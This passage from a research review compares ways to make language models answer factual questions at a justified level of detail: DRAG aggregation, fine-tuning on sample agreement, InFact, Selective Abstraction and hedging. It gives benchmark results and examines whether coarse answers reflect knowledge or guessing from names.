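DRAG improves on greedy decoding more by avoiding errors than by adding information. Its share of wrong answers is 15 percentage points lower, while its share of finest-level answers is only 5 percentage points lower. If the score deducted more than a third of a point for each error, DRAG would score higher even if coarse answers earned nothing.

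### Little-known people and places

Language models usually do worse on questions about obscure subjects. To see whether this also holds for coarse facts, Yona and colleagues sorted the questions by how often people viewed the Wikipedia page of the person or thing in each question, then split them into equal-sized groups.

With PaLM 2-L and DRAG, accuracy at the finest level fell steeply as page views declined, but GRANOLA accuracy levelled off. Greedy decoding did not show this pattern. PaLM 2-M, a smaller model, behaved the same way as PaLM 2-L but was less accurate throughout. Yona and colleagues conclude that the models do have knowledge of very rare subjects, but that it is coarser.

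This conclusion is less certain because accuracy excludes abstentions, and the paper does not report how often DRAG answered IDK in each group. Suppose DRAG answered 95 of 100 questions about well-known subjects and got 57 right, but answered only 80 of 100 about obscure subjects and got 48 right. Accuracy would be 60% in both groups, even though DRAG gave 9 fewer correct answers about obscure subjects. DRAG abstained on 6–7% of questions overall, which limits the distortion across the whole dataset, but most of those abstentions could be in the groups with the fewest page views.

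### Knowledge or a good guess

The GRANOLA paper raises a more serious objection, which is that coarse answers are easier to guess. If a person has a Russian-sounding name, a model can answer "Russia" without knowing anything about that person, but it is much less likely to guess the right city. The paper adds that the objection also depends on how one defines knowledge. For someone who only wants a correct answer, a lucky guess is as good as a recalled fact. But the difference between guessing and recalling matters for the paper's claim that standard tests underestimate what models know.

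Guessing from names could also explain the result for rare subjects. A model can guess about as much from an obscure person's name as from a famous person's, so the accuracy of these guesses need not fall as page views decrease. The accuracy curve would therefore level off whether the model was recalling coarse facts or guessing from names.

Earlier research shows that language models do guess in this way. In *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019), the language model BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. When the researchers removed benchmark questions whose answer appeared in the name of the thing asked about, such as who makes the Apple Watch, the score of BERT's smaller version fell from 29.2% to 22.3%. It fell further, to 20.2%, when they also removed questions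 where a person's name suggested the answer.

The wording of a question can also produce an answer. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) removed the subject from BERT's prompts and had it complete sentences such as "[blank] was born in [blank]". For more than half of the relations they tested, the distribution of BERT's answers correlated above 0.6 with the distribution it gave when the subject was included.

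These experiments used much older models than PaLM 2, but Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, found similar behaviour in Llama 2. They asked about invented names, so the model could not have memorised facts about them. They counted a completion as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the query. From the 13-billion-parameter version, they collected 9,224 confident completions that they could trace to cues such as the sound of a name. This is a problem for DRAG, which treats agreement between samples as a sign of knowledge, because a stable association between a name and a country would also make the samples agree.

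Answers to some types of question in EntityQuestions, the source dataset for GRANOLA-EQ, can be guessed even at the finest level of detail. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) tested Gemini and Gemma 2 models on 128 EntityQuestions questions. They compared up to 1,000 sampled answers per question with a list of the most common answers to the same type of question in the training set. With enough attempts, the list contained the correct answer more often than the samples did, even though it ignored whom or what the question was about. DRAG outputs only one answer, so it can't benefit from repeated attempts in this way. But a single guess is more likely to be right at a coarser level because there are fewer possible answers. For example, there are far fewer countries than towns.

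The aggregator could also add information that the model that gave the answers lacks. Merging Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin into "Germany" requires information about where the cities are, which the original model probably has too, since they are well known. But if the samples are the names of three obscure writers and the merged answer is "an American playwright", the aggregator may be adding a nationality and profession that the original model could not have given. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge a similar weakness in their own method, which assumes that a model able to name a place can also identify its region and country.

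### A control for guessing

Yona and colleagues did not include a control to separate knowledge from guessing. The most direct one would be a baseline that uses only the name and the type of question. For "Where was [X] born?", it would give the country that the name suggests, or the most common country in the dataset if the name suggests none. Researchers could grade it against the same gold lists as DRAG and compare the two within each page-view group, giving no credit for IDK. DRAG's lead over the baseline would estimate how much of its accuracy comes from knowledge of the particular person or thing.

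Running DRAG on invented names would show how often it gives a country when the only justified answer is IDK. Questions about real people with misleading names, such as Ceccaldi, would help distinguish recall from guessing, since recall should produce "France" and guessing from the name should produce "Italy". The original model could supply the region and country for each of its samples before they are merged, so that the aggregator's knowledge doesn't affect the result. If DRAG's lead over the baseline disappeared for the least-viewed pages, guessing would be enough to explain why its accuracy levels off there.

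## Fine-tuning, rewriting and hedging as other ways to avoid unsupported detail

DRAG leaves the model unchanged, so every question requires several samples and a merging step. In November 2026, Ellinger and Groh tested whether a model can instead learn to give a single answer at a suitable level of detail. They compared the trained models with DRAG, so they also retested the 2024 method on recent models.

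### Training a model on what its samples agree on

The experiment covers when and where 1,640 well-known people were born and died. The model answers each question 20 times, and its training target is the most specific value that at least 16 answers support. If the answers name different days but at least 16 fall in 1879, the target is "1879". If at least 16 answers are usable but no value has enough support, the target is "I don't know".

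Ellinger and Groh ignored correctness when they chose the targets, because they wanted to train each model to use the knowledge it already had, not to teach it new facts. The targets therefore differ a lot between models. For Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, 1,318 targets were full dates and 53 were centuries. For LFM2.5, with 1.2 billion parameters, 89 were full dates and 728 were centuries.

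As a control, they also trained LFM2.5 on its own ordinary answers, reworded in the same way. The model did slightly worse than before, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gains from the agreement targets.

The table shows the utility on people held out from training. A perfect score is 100, and each wrong answer counts as −100. "Best fixed level" means cutting every answer of the original model to the same level of detail, such as the year. The researchers chose that level after seeing the test results, which makes it harder to beat.

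| Model | Questions | Original | DRAG | Best fixed level | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | dates | −73.5 | −35.8 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | dates | −23.8 | −32.6 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | dates | 20.0 | 36.1 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | dates | −2.6 | 20.0 | 29.9 | 15.5 |
| LFM2.5 1.2B | places | −34.1 | −34.7 | −7.8 | 9.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | places | −12.0 | 16.6 | −4.0 | 4.8 |
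| Qwen3.5 9B | places | −19.3 | 18.0 | −7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | places | 19.2 | 19.7 | 19.2 | 16.5 |

DRAG beat the original model in six of the eight settings, though by only half a point for Gemma on places. Both failures involved the two smallest models. Each model merged its own samples, and some of LFM2.5's merged answers just repeated parts of the prompt. Ministral's accuracy on dates fell from 38% to 23% with DRAG. A stronger aggregator might have prevented this, but it could also have added knowledge the small model lacked.

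Fine-tuning and DRAG each did better in four settings. Only the four differences for LFM2.5 and Ministral are larger than the statistical uncertainty, and three of them favour fine-tuning. For Qwen and Gemma, the two methods are about equal, but the fine-tuned model only has to generate one answer, while DRAG has to sample 20 and merge them.

### Evidence that wrong dates often contain the right year

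Cutting dates to the year raised their accuracy from 38% to 75% for Ministral, from 61% to 84% for Qwen and from 50% to 83% for Gemma. This is good evidence for the GRANOLA paper's diagnosis that models add details they don't know to facts they do know. It is also less open to the objection about guessing, because a model may be able to guess a country from a name but can rarely guess an exact year that way. However, everyone in this test is famous, so we can learn little from it about the obscure subjects for which the GRANOLA paper reported coarse knowledge.

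Fine-tuning can also do worse than answering at a fixed level. With Gemma, always giving the year scored 29.9 on dates, while the fine-tuned model scored 15.5, partly because Gemma's samples often agreed on a false answer. On questions set aside for development, Gemma's date targets had a utility of 26.4, compared with about 45 for Qwen's and Ministral's.

For example, the original Gemma model dated the film director David Lean's death to April 20, 1991. The fine-tuned model answered April 1991, which is correct because he died on April 16. But all 20 samples put the chemist Harold Urey's birth in 1898, so the fine-tuned model also gave 1898, although he was born in 1893.

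The gains also depend on the penalty for errors. When scores were calculated without it, fine-tuning still improved the date scores of every model except Qwen, but it lowered the place scores of all four, with Ministral's falling from 43.9 to 11.1. So on places, the smaller models benefited by making fewer errors, even though the amount of correct information they gave fell.

### Where fine-tuning failed

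Ellinger and Groh also tested the models on GRANOLA-EQ questions whose answer is an author, owner, spouse or record label. They had left these four kinds of question out of training. They compared answers using the ranking described earlier, which places abstentions below correct answers and above errors. The table leaves out ties and pairs in which both answers were wrong.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Fine-tuned answer wins | Original answer wins |
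|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 | 7% | 38% | 46% | 4% |
| Ministral | 12% | 36% | 32% | 6% |
| Qwen | 20% | 53% | 39% | 12% |
| Gemma | 25% | 36% | 14% | 47% |

Fine-tuning made Gemma more accurate, but its new answers still lost most comparisons with its original ones because it nearly stopped abstaining. Its abstentions fell from 51% to 3%, and its errors rose from 24% to 61%. In 916 of the 1,103 comparisons that the original answer won, the fine-tuned model had replaced an abstention with an error.

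The training data probably explain this. Only 105 of Gemma's 4,414 training targets were "I don't know", because its samples about famous people nearly always agreed on something. Ellinger and Groh suspect that the threshold of 16 in 20 encouraged the model to answer too often, but they did not retrain it with a stricter one.

They then compared each model with fixed generic answers, such as "[X] was written by an author". Fine-tuning raised the models' share of wins, but the generic answers still won more often against all four. They won 64% of comparisons with fine-tuned Gemma and lost 32%. This is partly because the ranking always counts a generic answer as correct, so generic answers beat every error and abstention. A more revealing result is that fine-tuned Qwen tied with the generic answer on 19% of the questions, so over a third of its correct answers were no more informative than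 "an author".

On every dataset, fine-tuning was more likely to make an answer coarser when the original model had given it a low probability. The odds were 1.3 to 11.3 times those for high-probability answers, according to the researchers' language-model judge.

### Training models to give more detail

Cohen and colleagues designed InFact to solve the opposite problem. They argue that models often give a vague answer when they have learned a more detailed one. For example, a model may have learned which Honolulu hospital Barack Obama was born in but answer "United States", because his name appears with the country far more often than with the hospital in its training data.

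InFact has two stages, which both use questions with ordered gold answers:

1. The model answers each question. If the answer is correct but coarse, it trains on a gold answer one level finer. If the answer is wrong, it trains on "I don't know".
2. The model then trains to maximise the reward described earlier, which is lower for coarser answers and negative for errors.

A third of the 3,000 training questions came from GRANOLA-EQ. On test questions from the same dataset, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 61.1% to 74.8%, and its informativeness from 53.4 to 64.2.

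Some of the gain in accuracy probably comes from abstaining on hard questions. On TriviaQA, the share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 53.5% to 70.1%, but the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 53.5% to 47.2%.

The GRANOLA scores also allow a rough estimate of how much vagueness lowered the original model's informativeness. If all its correct answers had been at the finest level, it would have scored 61.1 instead of 53.4, so vagueness lowered its score by at most 7.7 points, while wrong answers lowered it by 38.9. The trained model scored 64.2, which is above 61.1, so InFact must have increased the number of correct answers, not only their level of detail. These estimates assume that Cohen and colleagues averaged informativeness over all questions and that the original model rarely abstained.

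Both diagnoses can be right, because a model can make up a town for one person and name only the country for another whose town it could have named correctly. But unsupported detail seems to be the larger problem. In the 2024 experiment, 50% of PaLM 2-M's ordinary answers were wrong, while only 7% were correct but coarse.

The training methods conflict in how they treat a correct coarse answer. If a model answers "England", InFact trains it to say "Essex" without checking whether it knows the county. Ellinger and Groh's method would keep "England" unless the samples agreed on something finer. InFact may therefore teach some models to add detail for its own sake. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of the trained model's errors. The original model had also been wrong in 84% of them, but in 13% the trained model had given a much longer answer. They suspect that it had learned to treat longer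 answers as more informative.

### Rewriting long texts one claim at a time

A biography can contain dozens of facts, and the model may be sure of some and unsure of others. Abstaining from the whole text would waste the reliable parts. Goren and colleagues developed Selective Abstraction for such texts. It works in five steps:

1. The model writes its normal response.
2. It splits the response into short claims that each state one fact.
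3. It gives a confidence score for each claim.
4. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions and scores them as well. The most specific version above the threshold replaces the claim. If none qualifies, the claim is dropped.
5. It combines the remaining claims into a new text.

They illustrate the idea with a 2023 error by Google's chatbot Bard, which credited the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. "JWST has taken pictures of exoplanets" would have been correct and still informative.

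The threshold controls a trade-off between two quantities. Risk is the share of claims that a fact-checking program cannot support from Wikipedia. Coverage is the share of the original information that remains, calculated with the Wikidata measure described earlier. A higher threshold usually lowers both. If R(φ) is the risk at coverage φ, the area under the risk-coverage curve is

AURC = ∫ R(φ) dφ.

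A smaller area means fewer false claims for the same amount of information.

Goren and colleagues tested five models on FactScore prompts for biographies and LongFact prompts on a wide range of subjects. Selective Abstraction reduced the area by up to 35.61% compared with deleting doubtful claims. That largest reduction was for GPT-5.2 on FactScore, where the area, multiplied by 100, was 11.64 with deletion and 7.49 with Selective Abstraction. The average reduction was 20.68% on FactScore and 13.24% on LongFact.

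Most of this benefit comes from rewriting doubtful claims instead of deleting them. The full method, which produces a series of ever less specific versions, reduced the area by only 7–8% on average compared with revising each doubtful claim once.

They also adapted DRAG to long texts by merging five complete responses. At the same coverage, its risk averaged 16 percentage points higher than Selective Abstraction's on FactScore and 26 points higher on LongFact. DRAG was designed for short answers, so these results are weak evidence of how well it handles a single question.

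Selective Abstraction needs several extra calls to the model, and it can't correct a false claim that the model is confident about. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for software agents that adds outside evidence and keeps, coarsens or omits each claim depending on how well the available evidence supports it. On LongFact, this raised the paper's utility score from 0.846 to 0.913, but deleting unsupported claims alone reached 0.902, so coarsening added little.

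Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, make a claim vaguer until it covers a large enough share of the model's sampled answers. They set that share using separate test questions, which lets them guarantee a chosen level of accuracy with high probability. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the vaguer claim is useful. A model they trained to rewrite claims this way turned "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" into "born in the year 1994" at a medium confidence setting. At a higher setting, it wrote that he was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate".

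### Hedging instead of leaving out the detail

A model can also keep a detailed answer and say that it is unsure. Yona, Aharoni and Geva studied this option in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), published the same year as their GRANOLA paper. They argue that a model's wording should match its internal confidence. They measured confidence by sampling 20 more answers and counting how many did not contradict the first, then used a judge model to rate how certain the wording sounded. An answer is more faithful when the two scores are closer.

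They tested five Gemini and GPT models from 2023 and 2024. On their summary measure, a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5, and a perfectly faithful one scores 1. With prompts that asked for hedging, the models scored 0.70 at best and mostly below 0.60. With a prompt that asked for a suitable level of detail, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.54.

That low score does not show that coarse answers failed. The measure gives every level of confidence equal weight, so a model that always sounds certain gets 0.5 whatever its actual confidence. If the prompt had led a model to replace a doubtful date with a year it had high confidence in, the score would not have reflected the improvement.

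The main argument for hedging is that it keeps details that may be right. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, consider a group of answers in which a model has 60% confidence. If that confidence is accurate, abstaining on all of them to avoid the 40% that are wrong also loses the 60% that are right. In their simulation, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% through abstention meant losing 52% of the correct answers. Hedging keeps these answers and warns the reader that they may be wrong. Yona and her colleagues therefore propose using "hallucination" only for errors that a model states with confidence.

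They compare hedging with abstaining and do not consider a coarser answer as a third option. They come closest when they suggest that a model writing a long text could flag a specific date as uncertain. Their definition of confidence does allow for different levels of detail, since "August 4, 1961" does not contradict "1961".

Ellinger and Groh object that a hedge may not show which part of an answer is in doubt. In "Probably March 10, 1879", the doubt could be about the day, the month or the year, whereas the answer "1879" clearly asserts only the year. Jiang and colleagues add that readers can't tell exactly how much doubt a word such as "likely" expresses.

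Whether it is better to hedge a detail or leave it out depends on how the samples disagree. ChatGPT gave three different days for Mark Bils's birthday, so "probably March 22, 1958" would have given the reader little more information than "1958". If 12 of 20 samples had named the same day, answering only "1958" could have left out a detail that was more likely right than wrong.

A model can also combine the two, as Ellinger and Groh suggest for future work. "In 1879, possibly on March 10" states the year firmly and limits the doubt to the day and month. The faithfulness measure suits such an answer because it rates each assertion separately. Ellinger and Groh's scoring software, however, keeps the most specific date in a response, so it would treat this answer as a full date. Albert Einstein, the subject of their example, was born on March 14, so the answer would score −1, while "1879" alone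 would score 0.54.
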